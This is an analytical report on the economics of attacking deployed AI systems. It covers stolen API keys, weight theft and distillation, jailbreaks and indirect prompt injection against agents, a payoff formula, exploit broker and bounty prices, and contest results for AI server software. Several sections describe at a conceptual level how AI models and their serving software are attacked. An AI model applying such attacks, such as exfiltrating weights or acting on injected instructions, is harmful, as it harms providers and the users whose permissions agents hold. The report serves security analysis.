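# What attackers stand to gain from exploiting deployed AI systems

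## How an attack on an AI system pays

A large language model is a program that learns to write text by training on a vast amount of it. Few users run one themselves. The company that owns the model, the provider, keeps it on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet and pay by the amount of text they send and receive. Other businesses build products on that service. Some of these products are agents, programs in which the model's output triggers actions such as sending an email or paying an invoice. An attacker can profit at several points in this arrangement, and the sums vary enormously between them.

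### Targets and attackers

One of an attacker's four possible targets is the serving infrastructure, the servers, chips and software that run a model for its users. Breaking in may give the attacker computing power or customers' data, and sometimes the model itself. An attacker can also profit without breaking in, by using a copied API key. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid model and bills the key's owner, so anyone who copies it can spend the owner's money. LLMjacking means using or reselling access to a language model that someone else pays for. Attackers can sell this access through relay services, resellers that pass customers' requests to a model through pooled accounts or keys, some of them stolen.

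Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of rented models, counts them among a provider's most valuable assets. Stealing them means moving a lot of data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who has already broken into the model server but must still send the weights out over the network slowly enough to escape notice. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, avoids this problem because it needs only a customer's access. The copier sends many questions and trains a model on the answers. According to *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025), this saves most of the expense of gathering data and paying people to label it. Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight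 model, because anyone may download them.

Attackers can also target a system's safeguards and instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. The instructions, called the system prompt, are the text a developer puts before every conversation. Developers increasingly regard this text as intellectual property, so it too can be worth copying.

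Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also recognises a direct form, in which a malicious user types the instructions. The indirect form matters more for agents because the instructions sit in a web page or an email and the victim is the person whose permissions the agent holds. The weakness is hard to remove because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as one sequence. Zhou and colleagues find nothing in current models that enforces a boundary between them.

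Attackers want different things. Criminals want money. A rival company wants the other firm's model or customers, and may benefit just from raising that firm's costs. *Chatter Attack* (2026) lists business competitors among those who might provoke a model into needlessly long answers, which use up the provider's computing time but bring the attacker no cash. States want intelligence or the means to disable others' infrastructure, and can spend money without expecting a return. Hobbyists act out of curiosity or for a cause. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, as an example of an attack motivated by curiosity, and the 1996 defacement of the US Justice Department's website as one motivated by ideology.

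Published research is a poor guide to which of these attacks pay. Of the studies in the review by Zhou and colleagues, 44.2% concern whether a model behaves as it should, a category that includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. Studies of the service's honesty, its availability and cost, and accountability together make up only 13.3%. The real imbalance is probably greater, since the review included only a sample of the work on behaviour.

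### The payoff formula

An exploit is a working method that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. The habit of treating the decision to build one as a business decision goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed to explain crime with the economist's usual analysis of choice and to do without special theories of the criminal mind. Carlini and colleagues apply the idea to software in what they call a toy model:

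**value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

"Profit per exploit" is what the attacker clears on each victim. The attacker pays most of the cost up front, whatever the number of victims. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have targeted popular programs and extracted money from every victim in the same crude way. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about fixed costs and adds that AI agents lower them, which makes small and badly maintained systems worth attacking.

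This reasoning fits prompt injection against a popular agent, where one method can target many users, better than it fits an exploit against the servers of a single large provider. That exploit has one direct victim, so all its value has to come from the profit on that one break-in.

Carlini and colleagues do not develop the formula further. The next three steps are this report's own extension, not a published result, though each has a precedent.

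**Chance of success.** Let N be the number of targets the attacker tries, rather than the number hit, and p the share of attempts that succeed. The toy model, which Carlini and colleagues adapted from Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), left out p. The 2017 paper, *On the Economics of Ransomware*, studies malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its model includes a probability that each organisation falls victim, the victim's decision whether to pay, a cost that rises with the attacker's effort and a fixed development cost. An attacker who expects a net loss does not attack.

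The chance that an attack succeeds can greatly affect its profit. In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), an attack costs $4,200. If 56% of victims pay, the attacker needs a ransom of $7,500 to break even. Also allowing for failed attacks raises the break-even ransom to about $13,900. Carlini and colleagues remark that if 10% of attempts fail, the attack loses only 10% of its potential value. That is true of revenue, but the up-front cost stays the same, so an attack with a thin margin can lose its whole profit.

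The profit per exploit can be written as L times k, where L is what each victim loses and k is the share of that loss the attacker can turn into cash after paying helpers and middlemen. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how small k can be. It cites stolen bank logins with a face value of $10 million on offer for $500, and another batch that the security company Symantec valued at $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million, about 3%. The passwords were cheap because banks can reverse most transfers. To get money out for good, a thief needs a "mule", who accepts the reversible transfer and sends on cash that nobody can recall, and mules are scarce. In one theft of $2 million from a business, $1.8 million was returned.

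These figures about American bank accounts are old, and they are asking prices. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of an actual sale. Stolen computing time differs in an important way, because nobody can reverse a computation after it has run, but the thief still needs a use for the computing time or a buyer.

**Expected penalty.** Finally, subtract q, the chance of punishment, times F, what the punishment would cost the attacker in money terms. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) has a comparable term: it takes the value of the machines an attacker has compromised and deducts both the cost of each action and a penalty for detection. The whole formula then reads:

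**attacker's gain = (N × p × k × L) − C − (q × F)**

where C is the cost of finding the flaw and building and running the exploit.

For most online crime, q seems to be tiny. InformationWeek's *To Catch a Cybercriminal* repeats a prosecution rate of 0.05% from a 2020 World Economic Forum report. At that rate, a punishment worth $2 million to the offender takes $1,000 off the expected value of an attack. The figure is old, second-hand and covers all cybercrime, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. It may also be wrong to treat q as a constant. In the model of *Cybercrime and Punishment*, only failed crimes leave enough evidence for a conviction, and heavier penalties make criminals put in more effort. A rival company is more exposed than a gang abroad because it has an address, assets and customers, and F could be ruinous for it even where q is small.

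The weakest part of the extended formula is k, which treats the attacker's benefit as a share of the victim's loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the owner with the original, and may save more in training costs than the owner loses. In that case k is above 1 and is no longer a share. A competitor who runs up a provider's computing bill has a k of zero but still benefits. For states and hobbyists, the product of k and L has to represent a benefit that isn't measured in money, so any value assigned to it is a guess.

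### Five figures for one flaw

What an exploit is "worth" can mean several different amounts. The attacker's gain is the money or other benefit the attacker receives, minus costs. The victim's loss is what the attack costs the target, and it is often much larger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts the damage from a successful ransomware attack at $0.8 million and the ransom at $165,000, or nearly five dollars of harm for every dollar the gang receives, before its expenses. These figures are modelling assumptions, but *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, also found that criminals' revenue was well below their victims' direct losses. The cost to everyone else can be greater still. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably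 spent more than a billion dollars on keeping spam out.

A bug bounty is a reward a vendor pays for a privately reported flaw. An exploit broker is a company that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Brokers want zero-days, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about and so has not fixed. They value exploit chains even more, because these combine several exploits to give full, reliable access to a target. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), bounties pay for evidence the vendor can act on, while the private market pays for exclusive, working exploits, at prices that run into the millions for phones.

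The remaining figure is the cost of producing the exploit. It limits supply but does not fix the price, which also depends on what the buyer can do with the exploit, how scarce it is and what substitutes exist. Pesoli and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts by its model, which produced two crude browser exploits. That is about $2,000 each, but the test environment had security features removed, and the browser's other defences would have blunted both exploits. The figure therefore doesn't show what it would cost to produce an exploit that a broker would buy.

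Bounties are public and attackers' gains usually are not, so gains are sometimes estimated from bounties. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) assumes that the attacker gains about three times the researcher's total reward. It also tests this assumption, and a lower gain can reverse its answer to whether anti-spam measures on bounty platforms hurt or help vendors.

A hypothetical example shows how widely the figures can vary. Suppose several companies use the same flawed software to serve their models. Somebody spends $60,000 in time and equipment to find the flaw and build a reliable exploit. The vendor would pay $20,000 for a private report, and a broker would pay $400,000 for exclusive rights. A criminal who keeps the exploit instead attacks ten companies and breaks into four. Each of the four loses $1.5 million in computing bills, downtime and repairs, and the criminal turns 5%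 of that into cash. The criminal also faces a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $2 million. The expected gain is 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 × $1,500,000, minus $60,000 for the exploit and $20,000 for the risk of punishment, which makes $220,000.

| Figure | Whose money it is | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | The vendor's, for a private report | $20,000 |
| Cost of producing the exploit | The finder's, before any income | $60,000 |
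| Attacker's gain | The criminal's, after costs and expected penalty | $220,000 |
| Broker's offer | The broker's, for exclusive rights | $400,000 |
| Victims' loss | The four companies' | $6,000,000 |

The largest figure is 300 times the smallest. An honest finder who takes the bounty loses $40,000, and the criminal would make more by selling to the broker, if the broker will deal with criminals. The criminal's gain also depends heavily on the share turned into cash. If that share falls from 5% to 1%, the takings fall to $60,000 and the attack loses $20,000, while the victims still lose $6 million.

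There are four views on which figure is the right starting point for AI systems. One is that AI servers run ordinary software, so the prices of software exploits apply to them too. Another is that the profit comes from stolen access, which criminals can use or resell without owning a rare exploit. A third is that jailbreaks and copied system prompts sell for little, however much trouble they cause the provider. The fourth is that model weights are a strategic asset, worth so much to a few states and companies that no market price can measure their value.

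## How software exploits are bought and sold

Exploit prices can guide an estimate for AI systems only if it is clear what buyers of ordinary exploits are paying for. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four goods that people tend to call "a bug". A defect is a mistake in a program. An exploit primitive is a tested way to use that mistake, such as to read memory that should be off limits. A chain combines several primitives. Access is what the chain provides, such as the messages on a phone or the files on a server. Bounty programmes buy defects, brokers buy primitives and chains, and many intelligence services and criminals would rather buy access and leave the technical work to others.

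### Who buys, and what they pay for

A vendor that pays a bounty only wants to fix the flaw, so the researcher doesn't have to make the exploit reliable or hide it from security software. Ellis reports that Apple raised its top bounty for a full exploit chain to $2 million in 2025. Google's programme paid more than $17 million that year, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

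Bounties get much larger when the code itself holds money. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, offered $15.5 million in 2024 for a critical flaw in the core programs of its new version, $1 million for a high-risk flaw and $100,000 for a medium one. Fortune (2024) reported that finders had to disclose the flaw to Uniswap within 24 hours and keep it secret until Uniswap had fixed it. A thief who breaks code like this can take the money directly, without the money mules a bank thief needs, so the bounty has to compete with an unusually large criminal gain.

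Brokers pay sellers for secrecy as well as for working code. In 2016 the broker Exodus Intelligence offered sellers a possible quarterly bonus for telling nobody else about a flaw. Fortune (2016) explained that a vendor that hears of a flaw can patch it and make the exploit useless. The governments that buy from brokers set aside money for buying exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a catalogue of about 150 prices on the same site as Ellis's paper, includes a leaked line from the US National Security Agency's 2013 budget that allotted $25.1 million to secret purchases of software flaws.

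Governments also buy ready-made access to phones and email inboxes. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, or $115,000 a phone in total, according to a leaked 2016 price list in the catalogue. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. China's government can also get flaws without paying a broker's price. Chinese rules from 2021 require flaws to be disclosed to a ministry within 48 hours. An iPhone exploit chain that won $200,000 at a Chinese hacking contest in 2018 was later used in attacks on Uyghurs.

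Criminals mostly want access too, and they care little how they get it. Ellis argues that a ransomware gang is indifferent between a stolen password, an exploit for a flaw with a published fix and a zero-day if each gets it into the same network. It can make sense to buy a $5,000 cloud account from an access seller even when a better exploit exists. This limits what most criminals will pay for a zero-day, whatever it cost to develop.

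### What brokers advertise

Most brokers used to keep their prices private. Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first to publish a price list. Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, announced a $30 million buying programme in April 2024 (Paganini, 2024, *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*). The Zerodium figures below come from its price list, and the Crowdfense figures come from SC Media.

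| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | up to $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $80,000 | $500,000 | up to $3 million |
| WhatsApp | none listed | $1.5 million | $3–5 million |
| Apache or IIS web server | none listed | $250,000 | none listed |

Crowdfense's highest offer was $9 million for an exploit that arrives by text message and requires no action from the victim, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for phone exploit chains in 2023. In August 2025 a new company, Advanced Security Solutions, offered the same amount for tools that can hack any smartphone, and up to $2 million for exploits against Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp,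 as Red Hot Cyber reported.

The most recent large offer is also the least believable. In July 2026 a company called IRIS C2 was advertising payouts of $10,000 to $7 million, but an advertised price doesn't show that a company will pay it. Krebs on Security (2026) found that the two men behind the company had pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022. Its parent company had registered as a US federal contractor but did not appear to be working on any direct government contract.

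It is unclear whether Zerodium still trades. ForkLog reports that its business model had become less competitive by the mid-2020s, as richer competitors arrived and faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of its exploits. The catalogue lists a founding date for the company but no closing date. Zerodium's old prices are still useful as history, but not as evidence of current offers.

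### What sellers have actually received

An advertised price does not commit the buyer to pay it. Zerodium's terms in 2015 let it decline to make an offer "for any/no reason" (Fortune, 2015). Mark Dowd, whose company sold exploits to Western governments, discussed his slide on Zerodium's $2.5 million Android price on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. He emphasizes that the price is "up to" that amount, so the actual payment may be much lower.

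The catalogue therefore ranks price evidence in eight tiers. Sales proved in court come first, then leaked invoices and contracts, then amounts disclosed by governments, then journalism with named sources. It treats only these four tiers as confirmed sales. Below them are single-outlet reports with anonymous sources, brokers' public offers, asking prices on forums and, last, industry estimates. The ranking is sensible, but AI research agents did much of the compiling, and some of the catalogue's conclusions don't hold up. The confirmed sales are also an unusual sample, since most became public because someone leaked them, sued or got caught.

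The main court case is that of Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, who received $1.3 million from the broker Operation Zero for eight items, or about $162,000 each. Both Ellis and the catalogue compare this with the broker's $20 million offer, and the catalogue calls the gap the most important data point in modern pricing. The comparison is poor because the $20 million was for a complete chain, whereas Williams pleaded guilty to selling "cyber-exploit components", as Uren (2025) reported in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. He was also selling stolen goods, which probably weakened his bargaining position. The catalogue uses the case to illustrate a rule that brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised ceilings, but $162,000 is less than 1% of $20 million.

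Better evidence on bargaining comes from the leaked emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. In 2014 it bought exclusive rights to a Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller had asked for $150,000. It bought an Adobe Reader exploit, listed at $100,000, for $80,500. The best-known single purchase was in 2016, when the FBI paid $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C. Later that year Zerodium offered $1.5 million for an iPhone exploit, but that exploit had to work remotely, while the FBI already had the phone.

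Price lists can also understate what buyers pay. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart, who studied the market for the RAND Corporation, that its exploits cost three to five times the prices on Zerodium's list. In 2023, the head of Operation Zero said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them, according to SecurityWeek. He had an interest in saying so, because he was advertising against both companies at the time, but his claim fits the research firm's account.

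### Cheats, and the difficulty of proving an exploit

Prices on criminal forums are worse evidence than brokers' price lists. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio looked at chat rooms where people offered stolen credentials in bulk for pennies on the dollar, and argued that this made little sense. Someone holding a login worth $1,000 to a thief has no reason to sell it for $10. Their explanation is that these were lemon markets full of "rippers", sellers who cheat their customers.

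In a lemon market, buyers can't tell good merchandise from bad. If half the sellers are cheats, a buyer will pay at most half of what real goods are worth. Some sellers with real goods find this too little and leave, which raises the share of cheats, and buyers cut their offers again. The resulting low prices reflect buyers' distrust and may be almost useless for estimating the value of goods that work. Herley and Florêncio studied credentials, but an exploit is harder to check than a password, so the problem should be at least as bad for exploits.

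In June 2026 Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026) recorded a seller asking $50,000 for an exploit that turns limited access to an Android phone into full control. Brokers had historically priced this kind of exploit at $100,000 to $500,000. The seller may have asked for less because they lacked a broker's contacts, because the price of such exploits had fallen, or because there was no exploit.

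Even an honest seller has trouble proving that an exploit is real, because a buyer who has seen enough to be sure it works may have seen enough to rebuild it. A video of the exploit working is easy to fake. If the seller runs the exploit against a phone the buyer controls, a skilled buyer can record what happens and study it. Naming the part of the phone that contains the flaw tells the buyer where to look. If the seller hands everything over first, a buyer with terms like Zerodium's can decline to make an offer, and the seller can't take the knowledge back.

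The buyer, in turn, worries that the seller will take the money and then resell the exploit or report it to the vendor. Paying in instalments helps, because it gives the seller a reason to keep the flaw secret until the last payment. Hacking Team, for example, paid for one Flash exploit half up front and the rest in two monthly payments. Middlemen can also vouch for both sides, and former brokers have put their commission at roughly 15–17%. At the top of the market, Ellis writes, people get in through trust networks, and customers are vetted by word of mouth. An outsider with an excellent exploit may therefore get far less for it than a known supplier would.

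### Reliability, exclusivity and upkeep

Different buyers can offer very different prices for the same exploit. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, described in 2007 how he had sold a flaw in Linux, the operating system that most servers run. One US agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. The extra $30,000 was for reliability against the agency's target. Finding the flaw took the same work whatever the offer, and Ablon and Bogart found that buyers often set prices regardless of how long the work took.

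Buyers may have to pay more for exclusive access to an exploit. In 2024, one forum seller asked half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for an exploit against a company's remote-access software, and a whole bitcoin for exclusive access. These were only asking prices, but they show the trade-off, since three non-exclusive sales would earn the seller more than one exclusive sale.

Buyers also pay for persistence, the ability to keep control of a device after it restarts. Zerodium's $2.5 million Android price in 2019 was for an exploit chain with persistence. Ellis thinks persistence has become less important on phones and computers because attackers increasingly work in memory and leave few files behind. It still matters on firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where security software is less likely to notice an intruder. This equipment is valuable to spies, but an archived Chinese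 price list in Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* priced exploits for it well below those for phones and computers.

Maintenance is the cost that outsiders most often forget. Any software update can break an exploit chain, so a government that pays millions for one is often paying for a supplier who will keep it working. Ellis estimates that, for the best-defended targets, upkeep exceeds the combined cost of finding the flaws and building the exploit within 12 to 18 months. Chains have also become longer, which makes them more likely to break. Dowd counted about five components in a 2015 exploit that took full control of an iPhone and about ten in its 2019 equivalent. If each component had a 95% chance of surviving an update (an invented figure), the five-part chain would survive 77% of updates and the ten-part chain only 60%.

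The final factor is the risk of detection. When a defender catches an exploit in use, the vendor can fix the flaw, and investigators may recognise the attacker's other tools from the way the exploit was built. Each extra victim raises the takings in the payoff formula but also adds to this risk, so using a zero-day on thousands of people shortens the time it is likely to keep working. Intelligence services can get enough value from a handful of targets to justify the price, so they can outbid criminals who need thousands.

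### How long an exploit lasts

The main evidence on lifetimes comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017). The study uses data on more than 200 flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group that researched and exploited them. About 40% were still unknown to the public when the study appeared (Federal Times, 2017). Such data are unusual because most research can count only disclosed flaws.

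The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Severe flaws lasted as long as minor ones, and flaws in widely used programs lasted as long as flaws in obscure ones (The Intercept, 2017), so a buyer in that period had little basis for guessing which purchases would last.

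Ellis calls 6.9 years the median lifespan of an exploit, but coverage in 2017 gave it as the average. If exploits die at a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years implies a median of about 4.8. A quarter would die within 2.0 years and three quarters within 9.6, which is fairly close to what RAND observed. About 13% of the surviving exploits would die each year, and one that had already lasted five years would be as likely to die in the next year as a new one.

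An exploit can lose its value through rediscovery, when somebody else finds the same flaw. RAND found a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year, and under 1% in 90 days. At the yearly rate, a flaw has about a one in three chance of being rediscovered within 6.9 years. In a study from the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris at Harvard's Belfer Center used public disclosure records and found much higher rates of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

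Ellis attributes the gap to the different populations, which seems right. Public records contain only flaws that someone found and reported, so they over-represent flaws that are easy to find, whereas the flaws RAND studied came from a single skilled group. The RAND rate also misses some rediscoveries, because Ablon counted a collision only when others had independently discovered and disclosed the flaw. A flaw that a second intelligence service found and kept secret didn't count. Ellis calls annual rates of 10–22% in 2017 "a floor", which is too strong when one of the two main studies found about 6%.

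### Whether cheap bug finding lowers exploit prices

All these lifetimes date from before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. Models have been finding such flaws in large numbers since early 2026, and people in the trade disagree about how this will affect prices.

Exploit prices could fall if AI makes flaws cheaper to find. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model about a thousand times in one search, for under $20,000, and reported several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, so the average cost per finding was below $833 if there were 24 and below $417 if there were 48. The run that found the most publicised flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $50, although nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If many more people can find flaws, more will have one to sell. Software vendors can run the same models,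 so buyers also have to expect flaws to be fixed sooner.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos found 271 bugs for Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. In May, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were all fixing near-record numbers of flaws or speeding up their releases, according to Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026). Some of those fixes have presumably stopped privately held exploits from working.

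Pesoli and colleagues object that a list of suspected bugs is a very different product from a working exploit chain. In an earlier project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 Firefox source files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, so a person had to read about five reports for each real flaw. If each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, the checking would cost $5,600 to $56,000. The hours and wages are assumed for a sensitivity test, but the result shows that checking can cost as much as the search. Turning an accepted flaw into something a broker would buy takes further work, and Anthropic's two crude browser exploits fell far short of that standard.

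They expect the market to split, with raw reports losing value, well-documented reports that save the vendor work gaining value, and reliable exploit chains remaining a separate, expensive product. Google's changes to its Android and Chrome reward programmes fit this, since it adjusted payments and bonuses to favour the kinds of report and categories of bug it now finds most useful. Google's record $17 million total for 2025 is weaker evidence, because it could have risen simply because Google received more good reports.

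In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that scarce exploits are becoming more valuable. He writes that everyone who puts a simple question to the same public model gets much the same bugs, so nobody can keep those bugs exclusive. Flaws that only one party can find keep their value, in his view, and each improvement in the tools leaves a new set of flaws that are harder to find. As evidence, he cites top broker prices of $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million today.

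The prices don't support the argument about shared models, though the argument is a good one. All of them are offers, not completed sales. Vlcek runs AISLE, which sells AI bug finding on the promise that it finds what others miss. His figure of $7–9 million matches Crowdfense's offers of April 2024, almost two years before the models in question appeared, so it can't show how the market responded to them. Another explanation for the earlier rise is that phones and browsers became harder to break into.

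If AI shortens the life of exploits, each one should be worth less to a buyer, which is in tension with the idea that AI will also raise their price. A government that values access to a certain phone at $2 million a year, for example, would pay up to $7 million for an exploit chain that lasts three and a half years, but only $2 million for one that lasts a year. It might well spend more in total, because it would have to keep buying replacements. The price of each chain would rise only if the government valued the access more than before, or had been paying much less than its limit. Both are possible, particularly if alternatives such as stolen accounts also become harder to get.

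A confirmed sale from 2026 would settle the matter, but the catalogue has none. The known prices from this year come from a forum listing and from IRIS C2's offers. The listing asks $50,000, which is below the old range for its type. IRIS C2 offers up to $7 million, the same as Crowdfense's price for iPhone exploits two years earlier.

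## The view that software exploit prices carry over to AI servers

Much of the software that runs an AI model is ordinary software. An inference server loads a model and answers requests to it. A gateway forwards requests to several models and tracks who pays. Container tools separate customers' programs on a shared machine, and agent frameworks connect a model to files, email and other tools. If flaws in these programs are like those in web servers and databases, and let an attacker do similar things, buyers should price them similarly.

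### Ordinary flaws, found by the same people

The Zero Day Initiative, a bug-buying programme of the security company Trend Micro, holds a hacking contest called Pwn2Own. Contestants demonstrate exploits live, and the organiser pays for them and reports the flaws to the vendors. The contest added a category for AI software in Berlin in 2025. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that the contest paid $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days that year, seven of them in the AI category.

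The flaws are mostly of familiar types. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the winning entries from this May. One contestant broke LiteLLM, a gateway, with three flaws that included code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code. Another broke Megatron Bridge, an NVIDIA tool for training models, with a path traversal, which makes a program open files outside its intended folder. Both kinds of flaw are much older than large language models, and so are some of the programs. The 2025 findings that Trend Micro (2026) mentions include CVE-2025-49844, a critical memory flaw in Redis, a database that websites used long before it was placed in an AI category.

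The best economic argument for the view is probably that the people who find these flaws also work on other software. STARLabs SG, a security company, won $40,000 in Berlin for breaking LM Studio, which runs models on a user's own computer. It also won $200,000 for breaking VMware ESXi, which divides one physical server into many virtual ones. If buyers paid a large premium for AI exploits, teams like STARLabs could switch to finding them, and the extra supply would bring the premium down.

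### What a hijacked server yields

Chip time is the easiest part of the yield to price, because companies rent out the same chips by the hour. A thief can resell the time or use it to mine cryptocurrency. Mining on graphics chips became much less profitable in 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency that people mined on them, stopped using mining.

Suppose, using invented prices, that a server has eight chips, each of which could rent for $2 an hour or earn $1 a day from mining cryptocurrency. Renting the server out legally around the clock would bring in $384 a day. A thief would make $8 a day from mining, nearly all of it profit because the owner pays for the electricity. A thief who resold half the hours at a quarter of the normal price would make $48 a day. Reselling earns more than mining once the thief recovers about 2% of the rental value, but the thief has to find customers first,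 while mining can start immediately.

Over 30 days, the miner would take in $240 per server and the reseller $1,440, and the owner would lose up to $11,520 worth of computing time. An exploit that cost $40,000 would therefore have to work on 167 servers to pay for itself through mining, or 28 through resale. A buyer who pays that much for access to a few servers must want something other than income from mining or resale.

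Credentials may be worth more. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), servers with AI chips typically have broad permissions in their owner's cloud account that cover stored models, training data and often other accounts. An attacker who obtains the server's credentials could take over the whole account. A gateway also stores API keys for the providers it forwards requests to, and thieves can resell those keys.

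Customers' prompts are harder to value. AI servers typically keep copies of recent prompts in a database, and those prompts include source code, contracts and medical questions. A spy might pay well for one company's prompts, but a criminal would have to search through them for something to sell or use for blackmail.

An attacker can also reach the model's weights through the server, but these are often worth nothing to a thief, because programs like Ollama and vLLM mostly run open-weight models. The exception is a company's private model, or a public one trained further on the company's own data. Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) says one of the exploits contestants attempted against vLLM and Ollama would have given access to large companies' private models, datasets and prompts.

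### What contests and bounties pay

Wiz, a cloud security company, held its Zeroday Cloud contest in London in December 2025 with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SecurityWeek put the prize pool at $4.5 million. Contestants won $320,000 of it, about 7%, for 11 exploits. None of those exploits was against a program in the AI category, and the attempts on vLLM and Ollama ran out of time.

OpenAI's bounty is closer to a price for breaking into a model provider. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, and the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in core products such as ChatGPT. An exceptional critical finding can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and loyalty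 to the programme.

| Target | Where | Offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway | Pwn2Own Berlin, May 2026 | $40,000 | $40,000 paid |
| LM Studio, which runs models locally | Pwn2Own Berlin | $40,000 | $40,000 paid |
| Ollama, an inference server | Pwn2Own Berlin | $40,000 | $28,000 paid, one flaw already known |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Pwn2Own Berlin | $50,000 | $50,000 paid |
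| Chroma, an AI database | Pwn2Own Berlin | $20,000 | $20,000 paid |
| Oracle's AI database | Pwn2Own Berlin | $40,000 | Attempt failed |
| OpenAI Codex, a coding agent | Pwn2Own Berlin | $40,000 | $40,000 paid |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Pwn2Own Berlin | $40,000 | $20,000 paid three times, flaws already known |
| vLLM, an inference server | Zeroday Cloud, December 2025 | $40,000 | Attempt failed |
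| OpenAI's core products, critical flaw | OpenAI bounty, November 2026 | up to $30,000 base | Open offer |
| OpenAI's core products, exceptional flaw | OpenAI bounty | up to $172,000 with bonuses | Open offer |
| Microsoft Edge, a browser | Pwn2Own Berlin | $175,000 | $175,000 paid |
| Microsoft Exchange, an email server | Pwn2Own Berlin | $200,000 | $200,000 paid |
| nginx, a web server | Zeroday Cloud | $300,000 | No award |
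| Google Pixel 10, remote attack | Pwn2Own Ireland, October 2026 | $300,000 | $300,000 paid |

The failures in the table are weak evidence that a target is secure. Pwn2Own contestants get three ten-minute attempts, so an exploit that usually works can still fail there. Contestants failed to exploit Ollama in December but succeeded in May. Oracle's database also withstood an attempt in May, but *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a contestant exploited it on the first day in Ireland, along with LiteLLM and Codex. Three other AI targets in Berlin, llama.cpp, Dynamo and pgvector, had no entries on Childs's schedule, so nobody tested them there.

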